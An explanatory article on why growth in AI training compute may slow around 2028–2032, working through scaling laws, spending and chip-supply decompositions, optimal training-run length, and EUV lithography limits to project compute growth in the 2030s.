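# The limits of the 2020s AI compute scale-up, and AI progress after 2030 if transformative AI has not arrived

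## What the compute scale-up is and why many expect it to slow

The AI compute scale-up is the growth, since about 2010, in the computing power ("compute") that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The compute used for the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year, or roughly a thousandfold every five years. Chip factories and power grids grow far more slowly, so many forecasters expect compute growth to slow between about 2028 and 2032, and AI progress to slow with it, unless AI has by then become good enough to sustain its own progress. Benjamin Todd makes this argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026.

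### Measuring compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, including pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human-written data, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards what succeeded.

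According to the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a top speed of 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Together the chips could perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP over three months. The actual run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 35% of that maximum, because chips in a large cluster sit idle much of the time while they wait for data from one another.

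Forecasters also count chips, watts and dollars. Chips differ in speed, so the research institute Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined speed. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to the institute's *Trends in AI*. A gigawatt (GW) of compute means as many chips as a data centre can run on one billion watts, roughly the power demand of a million American homes.

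Growth rates differ between these units, which causes much confusion. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts those figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its computing speed roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

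### One training run and a whole compute stock

A company's compute stock is all the AI chips it has in operation at one time, whether owned or rented. It is much larger than the compute used for one training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. If OpenAI had used its entire stock at the end of 2025 for a run of that size, at the 35% efficiency of GPT-4's training, the run would have taken about ten days.

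No company uses its chips that way. Companies also need the same chips to answer users' questions and run researchers' experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a single leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it was running.

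Because one training run uses such a small share of a company's compute stock, the company can increase training compute faster than its stock for a while by giving one run a larger share. This is a one-time gain, and it could hide a slowdown at first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in a company's stock would slow first, and that its training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

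### Why more compute has made models better

With more operations to spend, developers can train a model that has more adjustable numbers inside it, which lets it capture subtler patterns, and they can feed it more data. By 2020 researchers had published evidence that the improvement follows a regular curve, which they called a scaling law. A common way to write it is

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts its data, and C is training compute. E is the error that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used. Researchers fit the constants A and α to their results. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the error above E, and that fraction is modest because α is small. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to keep multiplying, so forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how fast compute grows.

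"Law" is too strong a word for these relationships. As 80,000 Hours points out, they are regularities in data, and people care about what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. There is decent evidence that capability improves as loss falls. OpenAI found a predictable relationship between training compute and performance on 23 coding problems, across five orders of magnitude of compute (an order of magnitude is a tenfold increase).

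But some abilities show no trend until they appear. In 2025 Epoch AI gave proving a substantive new theorem as an example of a task on which models had not yet improved much with scale. By September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems. Scaling trends are most useful as a minimum forecast for tasks on which models are already improving, and they help little in predicting when models will be able to do other tasks.

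Developers also use compute for experiments. To find better methods, researchers train many trial models and compare them, and with more chips they can try more ideas at larger sizes. This leads to algorithmic progress, which means better methods that achieve the same result with less compute. If compute grew more slowly, companies would train smaller models than the old trend implied, and they would probably also find new methods more slowly. It is uncertain how much the discovery of new methods would slow. Epoch AI leans towards thinking that new methods depend on growing compute, but calls the question a key uncertainty in its forecast.

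### The growth rates now in use

Published growth rates for "AI compute" range from about 2x to 5x a year, mostly because they measure different things. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, uses the long-run growth rate of compute for the largest training runs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, measures worldwide AI compute in gigawatts.

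| What is growing | Unit | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, past decade | FLOP | about 4x | *From AGI to ASI* |
| Training runs of leading language models, since 2020 | FLOP | about 5x (range 4x to 6x) | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI chips, since 2022 | H100-equivalents | about 3.3x | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI chips, at present | GW | about 2.2x, down from 3.4x | Europe 2031 |
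| New AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | combined chip speed | about 2.5x | Epoch AI |

The two growth figures for the world stock of AI compute, 3.3x a year in H100-equivalents and 2.2x a year in gigawatts, differ partly because they use different units and cover different periods. If chips everywhere improved per watt as quickly as OpenAI's did, 2.2x a year in gigawatts would be about 2.9x in H100-equivalents. The 3.3x figure is also an average since 2022, while 2.2x is the current rate. Growth may still have slowed somewhat after accounting for both differences.

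None of these rates includes gains from better methods. To include them, forecasters multiply growth in physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress and call the result growth in effective compute. 80,000 Hours multiplies 4x by 3x to get 12x a year. *From AGI to ASI* gives about 10x, which it describes as conservative. Both figures are less certain than they look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x for algorithmic progress, so fourfold growth in training compute could mean 8x to 24x growth in effective compute.

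### Transformative AI and other milestones

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. This definition depends on AI's effects in the world, so testing a model is not enough to determine whether transformative AI has arrived.

80,000 Hours defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Epoch AI defines general intelligence slightly differently, as the ability to do any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. AGI could exist for some years before it had transformative effects, because businesses adopt new tools slowly, laws restrict some uses and a lot of work is physical. Conversely, Todd thinks that systems short of AGI might speed up AI research, robotics and science enough to have transformative effects.

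An automated coder, an AI that can take over an AI company's programming work, is a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects one around 2027 to 2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. Forecasts that seem to conflict by several years may be about different milestones.

The argument about compute depends on another threshold, the point at which AI can sustain its own progress. AI could do this either by earning enough to pay for the next round of chips or by doing enough of the research to make up for a shortage of human researchers. This threshold has no settled name, and an automated coder might or might not reach it.

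### The argument, premise by premise

Todd's article presents the case as a narrative, but its logic is easier to check as a list of premises, each with the test it must pass.

1. AI progress depends on inputs that multiply year after year, chiefly compute and research labour, so slower growth in those inputs means slower progress. A forecaster tests this by converting slower compute growth into slower AI progress and seeing how large the delay is.

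2. AI compute has outgrown chip production by taking a rising share of it. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the world's leading AI chips. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Testing this means splitting compute growth into parts that can and cannot last, then estimating how many AI chips the industry can make.

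3. Power and money will also become harder to find. By Todd's figures, AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Training runs a hundred times larger than those possible in 2028 would need trillions of dollars of investment. The tests are estimates of how much electricity suppliers can add and of what investors will pay for, with an allowance for construction times.

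4. The supply of researchers is limited too. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant pace of discovery needs a growing workforce. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field cannot repeat that many times. Whether it needs to depends on data, on new training methods and on how much research AI can do itself.

5. These limits start to bind at roughly the same time, between 2028 and 2032. One check on the date is whether growth has already slowed.

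6. Therefore, in those years, either AI becomes able to sustain its own progress or progress slows. If it slows before transformative AI has arrived, the chance of arrival in any given later year is lower than it was during the scale-up. This is the step that requires a forecaster to revise the odds if 2030 passes without transformative AI, and to describe a slower 2030s.

The compute scale-up is almost certain to slow eventually, because nothing can outgrow its supplies forever. The dispute is over when it will slow and how sharply, and people have been wrong about the date before. In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that a slowdown "may have already begun", citing the cost of training and the limited supply of chips. By its own figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of a landmark model from 2012, or growth of about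 5.3x a year. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since then.

The current version of this argument is based on better figures and allows for several more years of growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that compute can technically keep growing at its present rate until around 2030, and reports that experts disagree about what will happen after that. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute. Once they can no longer do so, fourfold annual growth would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

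Todd's conclusion is most open to doubt where it allows only two outcomes. Limits that look fixed today could be overcome if AI were earning trillions of dollars, because companies could then pay far more for electricity and chip factories. AI progress might also fall behind the old trend for a few years and still produce an automated coder in the early 2030s, after which it could speed up again. Todd includes this middle path among his three scenarios and admits that the two-way choice is a simplification.

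### Slower growth is not a halt

None of the main proponents expects AI progress to stop. 80,000 Hours expects a gradual slowing, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Even if companies' spending on chips stopped growing, each year's purchases would add to the chips already running, and the new chips would be better. Researchers can also keep training new models with the compute they have.

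In Todd's pessimistic case for chips, the lithography machines that print advanced chips limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029, while the chips improve by 30% a year. Compute would then grow by a little over 50% a year. At 50%, a tenfold increase takes nearly six years, compared with 20 months at the scale-up's fourfold annual growth. Ten years of 50% growth would still leave the world with almost 60 times as much AI compute as it had at the start.

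## Splitting compute growth into parts that can and cannot last

Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year because several smaller growth rates multiply together. Each year AI companies have spent more money, bought better chips, taken a larger share of chip production, and run training for longer. Chips can keep improving for decades, but any growth that comes from a rising share has to end because a share cannot pass 100%.

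### Two ways to write the product

The simpler formula counts money:

training compute = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is how much computing power a dollar spent on hardware buys. If spending grows 2.5x a year and price-performance grows 1.4x a year, training compute grows 3.5x a year. If "spending" means the cost of building the training system, multiplying it by price-performance gives the system's speed, and training compute also depends on how long the run lasts.

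The other formula counts silicon:

training compute = chip efficiency × chip area produced × share of chips in one run × training time

Chip efficiency is the FLOP per second from each square millimetre of chip, and chip area produced is the number of square millimetres made worldwide. A commenter proposed this version in 2025 in reply to Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Slowdown After 2028*. The commenter expected efficiency to grow 1.35x a year over the following three years, area 1.65x and the share 1.5x, for combined growth of about 3.3x a year, excluding changes in training time. Epoch AI finds that the training runs of leading language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Including this raises the total to 4.7x a year, close to the growth of about 5x that Epoch measures.

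The two formulas split the same growth into different factors. AI companies get a larger share of the world's chips by spending more on them, so a forecaster who multiplies a factor from one formula by a factor from the other may count the same gain twice.

### The factors that are shares

AI investment is already large relative to the American economy. Epoch AI estimates that companies worldwide are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, equivalent to about 3% of American GDP. American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024 (Klein 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). The largest cloud companies have recently raised their investment by about 70% a year. At that pace, worldwide AI spending would grow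 from 3% of American GDP to 10% in a little over two years, and to 100% in under seven.

A very large build-out can still leave little room for growth. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of American investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecoms booms. But it averages only about $1.3 trillion a year, not far above what the world spends on AI now.

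AI's share of advanced chip production has less room left to grow. All the main families of AI chips are moving in 2026 to N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. Until then, consumer electronics drove most N3 demand, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. The research firm puts AI at just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and projects 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. That would multiply AI's share by 1.4 in a year and leave room for a further factor of at most 1.16. These figures overstate how fast AI is taking over the industry, because some of the increase comes from AI chips that used to be made on older processes. But once AI has most of the advanced output, it can get more only as fast as TSMC adds factories and ASML supplies the machines to fill them.

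The "share of chips in one run" is the product of two shares, the developer's share of the world's AI chips and the run's share of the developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If two companies together held 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would reach 80% in just under five years. The leaders are still gaining share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing 2.5x.

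A model's final training run takes a minority of each company's research compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found this at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the documents they published before listing their shares. Companies could therefore make a single run several times larger by cutting back on experiments, but they may not want to. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out.

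### How long a training run can last

Competition limits how long a training run can usefully last. It is physically possible for a company to train one model for five years, but a rival that starts later can use better chips and methods, and still finish first or with a better model.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a short calculation. A developer with a fixed budget must finish a model by time T and chooses a starting time S. Price-performance grows exponentially at rate g, so the compute per dollar that the run achieves is

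F = H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

where H₀ is price-performance at time zero. Starting later raises the middle term and shrinks the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

g(T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run is one divided by the growth rate. With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, that is about 3.6 years. A company that waits to start also gets better algorithms, so the growth rate should include them too. Adding 0.541 a year for algorithms cuts the best length to 1.2 years.

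Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster algorithmic progress, 3x a year, and hardware price-performance growing 1.35x a year. The natural logarithms of those factors, 1.10 and 0.30, add up to 1.40, so the best run length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% range is 6 to 14 months. If runs keep lengthening at their present rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the range for that date is 2025 to 2029.

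This is a soft limit. It assumes that a developer can add new chips during a run as its budget grows. If it can't, it has another reason to start late, which is to wait for a larger budget, and the best run length is shorter. The limit also assumes that developers own their chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Sevilla and colleagues thought renting favours short runs on many chips just before the deadline.

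If algorithmic progress slowed to 1.5x a year, the best run length under the same formula would rise to 17 months, because a company would lose less by starting early. Training runs could then double in length once more, which would soften the slowdown for a year or two.

The contribution of longer training runs is less clear. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to them. On a logarithmic scale, however, a 1.4x yearly increase in run length accounts for close to a fifth of 5x yearly growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* calculated that if every run had lasted exactly one year, the compute used by leading models would have grown 3.2x a year instead of 4.8x.

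### Aschenbrenner's "this decade or bust"

The best-known argument from one-time gains appears in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), under the heading "this decade or bust". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had once thought it unreasonable to expect AGI in this decade in particular, since nobody knows what AGI requires. (By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.) He changed his mind after deciding that he should spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. A decade that covers many orders of magnitude should then get much more of the probability than one that covers few.

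He estimated that effective compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude in four years and by more than ten over the 2020s. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best. He gave three reasons why the growth of the 2020s could not be repeated.

- **Spending.** A million dollars was once an outrageous amount to spend on a model. Aschenbrenner expected training clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which he considered close to the most that companies or the economy could afford. After that, spending could grow only with GDP, at about 2% a year.
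- **Hardware.** AI chips improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them. Developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which take less work to multiply. Designers can make each of these changes only once.
- **Algorithms.** Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on research and hiring much of the world's technical talent, so they will find the easier improvements first. Aschenbrenner called this the most uncertain of the three.

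He concluded that the most likely year for AGI was late this decade or soon after. He thought that if the scale-up did not produce AGI within five to ten years, it "might be a long way out".

So far companies have scaled up at least as fast as he expected. In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that the largest training cluster of 2026 would have about a million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million. He guessed that total AI investment would be about $500 billion in 2026. Nine large cloud companies alone will invest $957 billion this year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, although some of that is not for AI. By his reasoning, faster spending will reach the ceiling sooner.

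His case is strongest for spending, because a share of GDP cannot exceed 100%, and weaker for hardware. Nesov distrusts attempts to subtract particular "one-time" improvements from Moore's law, because such improvements probably produced much of the past progress the law describes. Chip designers can move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers only once, but they may find other improvements.

### Nesov's calculation

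In 2025 Nesov used the money formula to work out how long a second scale-up of the same size would take. He began with the training systems companies had built or announced and projected the growth in their cost to 2030.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
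| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection | – | $770 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026, the speed of the largest system grows about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Each dollar buys about 1.4x more computing power every year. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending, with the cost of a system rising about 2.35x a year from 2024 to 2026. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was borderline plausible, but he did not think anyone would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. If it has not, spending stops rising and compute grows only through better price-performance, at 1.4x a year.

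From 2022 to 2028 the speed of the largest system grows about 2,000-fold. If something grows by a factor r each year, it takes n years to grow N-fold, where rⁿ = N. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = log N / log r

The base-10 logarithm of 2,000 is 3.30, that of 3.55 is 0.550 and that of 1.4 is 0.146. So a 2,000-fold gain takes

3.30 / 0.550 = 6.0 years at 3.55x a year

3.30 / 0.146 = 22.6 years at 1.4x a year

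Companies would therefore complete the second 2,000-fold gain around 2050. The second gain takes almost four times as long as the first because the time needed is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor. Comparing the growth factors directly understates the slowdown, since 3.55 is only 2.5 times 1.4.

The fast half of the calculation has held up. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The 2028 figure is less certain. A $140 billion system would need roughly 5 GW, and in the comments on his essay Nesov thought 2 GW was more likely in 2028, with 5 GW sites for a single company arriving between 2029 and 2031.

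### The reply from the supply side

The commenter who proposed the silicon formula agreed that compute growth would slow, but expected a milder slowdown. Once AI chips fill the advanced production lines, the share of chips in one run stops growing and its factor falls from 1.5x to 1x. Chip area then grows only as fast as the industry builds factories, which the commenter put at 1.3x a year. Chip efficiency also improves more slowly, at 1.2x. The product is 1.56x a year, and

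3.30 / 0.193 = 17.1 years

which puts the second 2,000-fold gain in 2045.

The commenter suggested that Nesov's estimate was lower partly because he held chip-makers' profit margins fixed. Nesov thought margins made little difference, but he raised his estimate for another reason, which was that the largest companies get richer over time, even after a bust. The biggest construction projects of the dot-com boom, around 2000, cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 money. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, Nesov supposed that the largest AI company of 2050 might invest three times $140 billion a year and spend two years of that investment on one training system. That system would cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure. At 1.4x a year, a sixfold gain takes about five years, so the date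 moves from 2050 to 2045.

That extra money amounts to spending growth of about 1.1x a year over the whole period. Multiplying this by 1.4x a year for price-performance gives compute growth of 1.54x a year, almost exactly the commenter's figure. The two agreed that about 1.55x a year was roughly plausible from 2028 to 2045. Benjamin Todd's pessimistic case for chips gives the same rate.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nesov revised his figure after seeing the commenter's, and every factor is a judgement about two future decades. The commenter allowed that 1.2x for both production and efficiency "could easily be" right, which would change the date to 2049. Nesov also expected spending to grow unevenly rather than by a steady 1.1x a year, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" followed by faster growth from a lower base. Both estimates assume that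 no transformative advance arrives before 2045, an assumption Nesov did not particularly expect to hold.

### If margins fall or spending keeps growing

Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, so if competition forced prices down, the same budget would buy more compute. Nesov calculated that avoidable margins were at most about 60% of the full cost of a training system. Removing them all would multiply compute per dollar by 2.5, a one-time gain. With growth of 1.4x a year, that would save a little under three of the 22 years. In a later comment, he estimated Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data centre, and removing that would save less than one year.

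If margins collapse before 2029, the extra compute will arrive during the boom and sharpen the contrast with the 2030s. So far, margins have risen. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's gross margin rose by 1.5 percentage points in one quarter, to 67.7%. Epoch AI reports that hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. While chips are this scarce, some of each extra dollar goes to higher prices instead of more compute.

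If spending grows with the economy, at 2% a year, annual compute growth rises only from 1.4x to 1.43x, which brings the date forward by about a year. All the dates below assume that the fast scale-up ends in 2028.

| Assumption after 2028 | Growth per year | Years to grow 2,000-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 3.55x | 6.0 | 2034 |
| Flat spending | 1.40x | 22.6 | about 2050 |
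| Flat spending, and margins of 25% of cost disappear | 1.40x after a one-time 1.33x | 21.7 | about 2050 |
| Flat spending, and margins of 60% of cost disappear | 1.40x after a one-time 2.5x | 19.9 | about 2048 |
| Spending grows 2% a year, with the economy | 1.43x | 21.3 | about 2049 |
| Spending grows 10% a year | 1.54x | 17.6 | about 2045 |
| Production 1.3x, efficiency 1.2x | 1.56x | 17.1 | about 2045 |
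| Production 1.2x, efficiency 1.2x | 1.44x | 20.8 | about 2049 |

Every slow case falls between 2045 and 2050, because even large one-time gains are small next to a factor of 2,000. These dates depend most on the assumption that price-performance or chip efficiency keeps improving for two decades after spending stalls. Some people who discussed Nesov's essay doubted this assumption, since chip-makers fund their research from sales.

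### Extrapolating a product whose factors are near their ceilings

Several of the factors that have driven up total training compute are about to stop growing. Forecasters commonly miss this because they extend the trend in the total, which has been a straight line on a logarithmic chart for years and doesn't show the separate factors.

By the commenter's figures, and Epoch AI's for training time, training compute rises 4.7x a year when all four factors are growing. When runs stop getting longer, growth drops to 3.3x a year. When a single run can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, it drops to 2.2x. If chip area then grows only as fast as new factories are built, growth is under 1.8x, and if chip efficiency slows too, it is 1.56x. A tenfold increase takes 18 months at 4.7x a year and more than five years at 1.56x.

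Total compute can keep growing after one factor reaches its ceiling, as long as another still has room to grow. When training runs reach their maximum length, developers can buy chips faster or train one model across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. When CSET warned of a slowdown in the early 2020s, almost every factor had room to grow. Aschenbrenner estimated that AI chips took only 5% to 10% of TSMC's leading-edge output as late as 2024, so the factories that print the processors had room for a tenfold increase. Memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processors to memory, had much less spare capacity, but TSMC was already building new packaging plants.

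## Estimating how many AI chips can be made

To estimate how fast chip production can grow once most of it goes to AI, forecasters work back from the finished chip to the machines that make it. The supplier that expands most slowly limits all the others. By about 2028, that supplier is likely to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to print the finest layers of advanced chips.

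### The supply chain

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but depend on TSMC to make them. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Google asked TSMC for more chips after demand for its AI products jumped in late 2025, but Nvidia had ordered earlier. TSMC could offer Google perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026, according to Patel, whose company tracks chip factories and data centres.

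TSMC makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. To print one layer, it coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light onto it through a stencil. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, goes through about 70 of these printing steps. About 20 of them need an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, and the rest use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked beside the processor. One stack of the newest kind moves about 2.5 terabytes of data a second. Ordinary memory taking up the same edge of the processor would move at most 0.13 terabytes a second, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. But a wafer of high-bandwidth memory holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory. Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30%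 of the largest technology companies' investment in 2026.

A few years ago, the main shortage was in capacity to package processors and memory together. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and TSMC expanded it quickly. Patel expects the tightest limit in 2026 and 2027 to be factory space, especially for memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years, so they have nowhere to put more machines until late 2027 or 2028. After that, he expects them to have the buildings but too few EUV machines to fill them. Memory makers and TSMC both need these machines, so they will compete for the same supply.

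### Growth by displacement

Taking capacity from phones and PCs has given AI chip production a very large one-time gain. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's output on its two most advanced processes, according to the AI Futures Project's April 2025 compute forecast. Going from 3% to the present share of about half would multiply AI chip output 17-fold without new factories, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same production lines. Taking the remaining capacity could at most double output again.

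AI's share of memory has more room to grow, because consumer devices still account for more than half of demand. Their share is falling quickly because AI companies pay more. Patel says phone makers used to sell 1.4 billion smartphones a year and now sell about 1.1 billion. SemiAnalysis projects 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales are cheap phones, which contain less memory, so halving phone sales frees less than half of the memory that phones use. High-bandwidth memory is also less dense, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces three or four gigabytes of phone memory.

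Romeo Dean's April 2025 forecast got the order of the shortages partly wrong. He expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in AI chip production to about 1.65x a year, with capacity for each doubling every year but rising complexity reducing that growth by a factor of 1.2. He thought wafers were very unlikely to be a limit before 2028, since AI would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's advanced lines by 2027. Memory did become scarce, but so did wafers, about two years earlier than he expected.

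Dean also expected growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25x a year once wafers became the limit. TSMC was then expanding its advanced lines by about 15% a year.

### Patel's EUV calculation

Patel's calculation starts with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were due to ship in late 2026. Making them requires about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. An EUV machine makes one pass each time it prints one layer on one wafer.

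N3 wafers: 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes

Other wafers: about 0.9 million passes

Total: about 2 million passes per gigawatt

Patel doesn't break down the 0.9 million passes, but they average about five for each of the other wafers, most of which are memory.

An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year it can make

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

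Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5. So 3.5 machines running for a year can print the chips for one gigawatt.

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. ASML could make about 70 that year and 80 the next, and Patel expected it to reach a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade even if it expanded very aggressively. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, these machines could print chips for 200 GW a year if they were all used for AI, which Patel doesn't expect.

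This ceiling is about eight times the 20 to 30 GW of new AI capacity that Patel estimated for 2026. Reaching it in four or five years would mean growth of 1.5x to 1.7x a year in gigawatts, and more in computing speed because chips keep improving. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. Patel considers that feasible, since 52 GW a year is about a quarter of the ceiling. But he thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much, and Elon Musk has spoken of launching 100 GW a year into space.

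### What the calculation implies for growth

For the 2030s, the growth rate matters more than the ceiling. ASML's sales add to a stock of machines that stay in use for a decade or more, so if it sells the same number every year, the stock grows by a smaller percentage each time. Patel gave no sales figures for 2028 and 2029, but 90 and 95 machines would fit his total. Starting from the middle of his range for early 2026:

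| Year | EUV machines at start | Added during year | Growth | Maximum AI chip output at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 70 | 25% | 79 GW a year |
| 2027 | 345 | 80 | 23% | 99 GW a year |
| 2028 | 425 | 90 | 21% | 121 GW a year |
| 2029 | 515 | 95 | 18% | 147 GW a year |
| 2030 | 610 | 100 | 16% | 174 GW a year |
| 2031 | 710 | 100 | 14% | 203 GW a year |
| 2035 | 1,110 | 100 | 9% | 317 GW a year |

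In Todd's pessimistic case for 80,000 Hours, the number of chips made grows 20% a year and chips get 30% better each year, so compute grows 1.56x a year. With the same improvement in chips, Patel's machine counts give slightly less, 1.48x if the number of machines grows 14% a year and 1.42x if it grows 9%. The lower figure is close to the 1.4x a year that Nesov expected if spending stopped rising. For the number of chips to keep growing 20% a year through the 2030s, ASML would have to keep increasing its sales or make its machines faster.

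Todd cites Patel for the 20% figure and adds that it agrees with the forecast in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The scenario describes a recommended future in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so its later events are a poor guide to how fast chipmakers would expand without that intervention.

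These growth rates apply to yearly output. Growth in the total stock of compute slows later, because each year's output is large compared with the chips already running. Suppose the world's stock has been growing 3.3x a year and growth in output suddenly drops to 1.56x. If companies retire no chips, the stock would still grow about 2.1x in the first year, 1.8x in the second and 1.7x in the third. If a limit on EUV machines took hold in 2029, growth in total compute would therefore take several years to fall to 50% a year.

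### Forecasts of the world's compute stock

Forecasts in gigawatts are easy to misread, because some give a year's output and others everything in operation.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GW a year | Yearly output at the end of 2030, if every EUV machine served AI | Patel |
| 435 GW | Total stock by 2030, forecast in 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| 300 GW | Total stock by 2030, more recent forecast | AI Futures Project |
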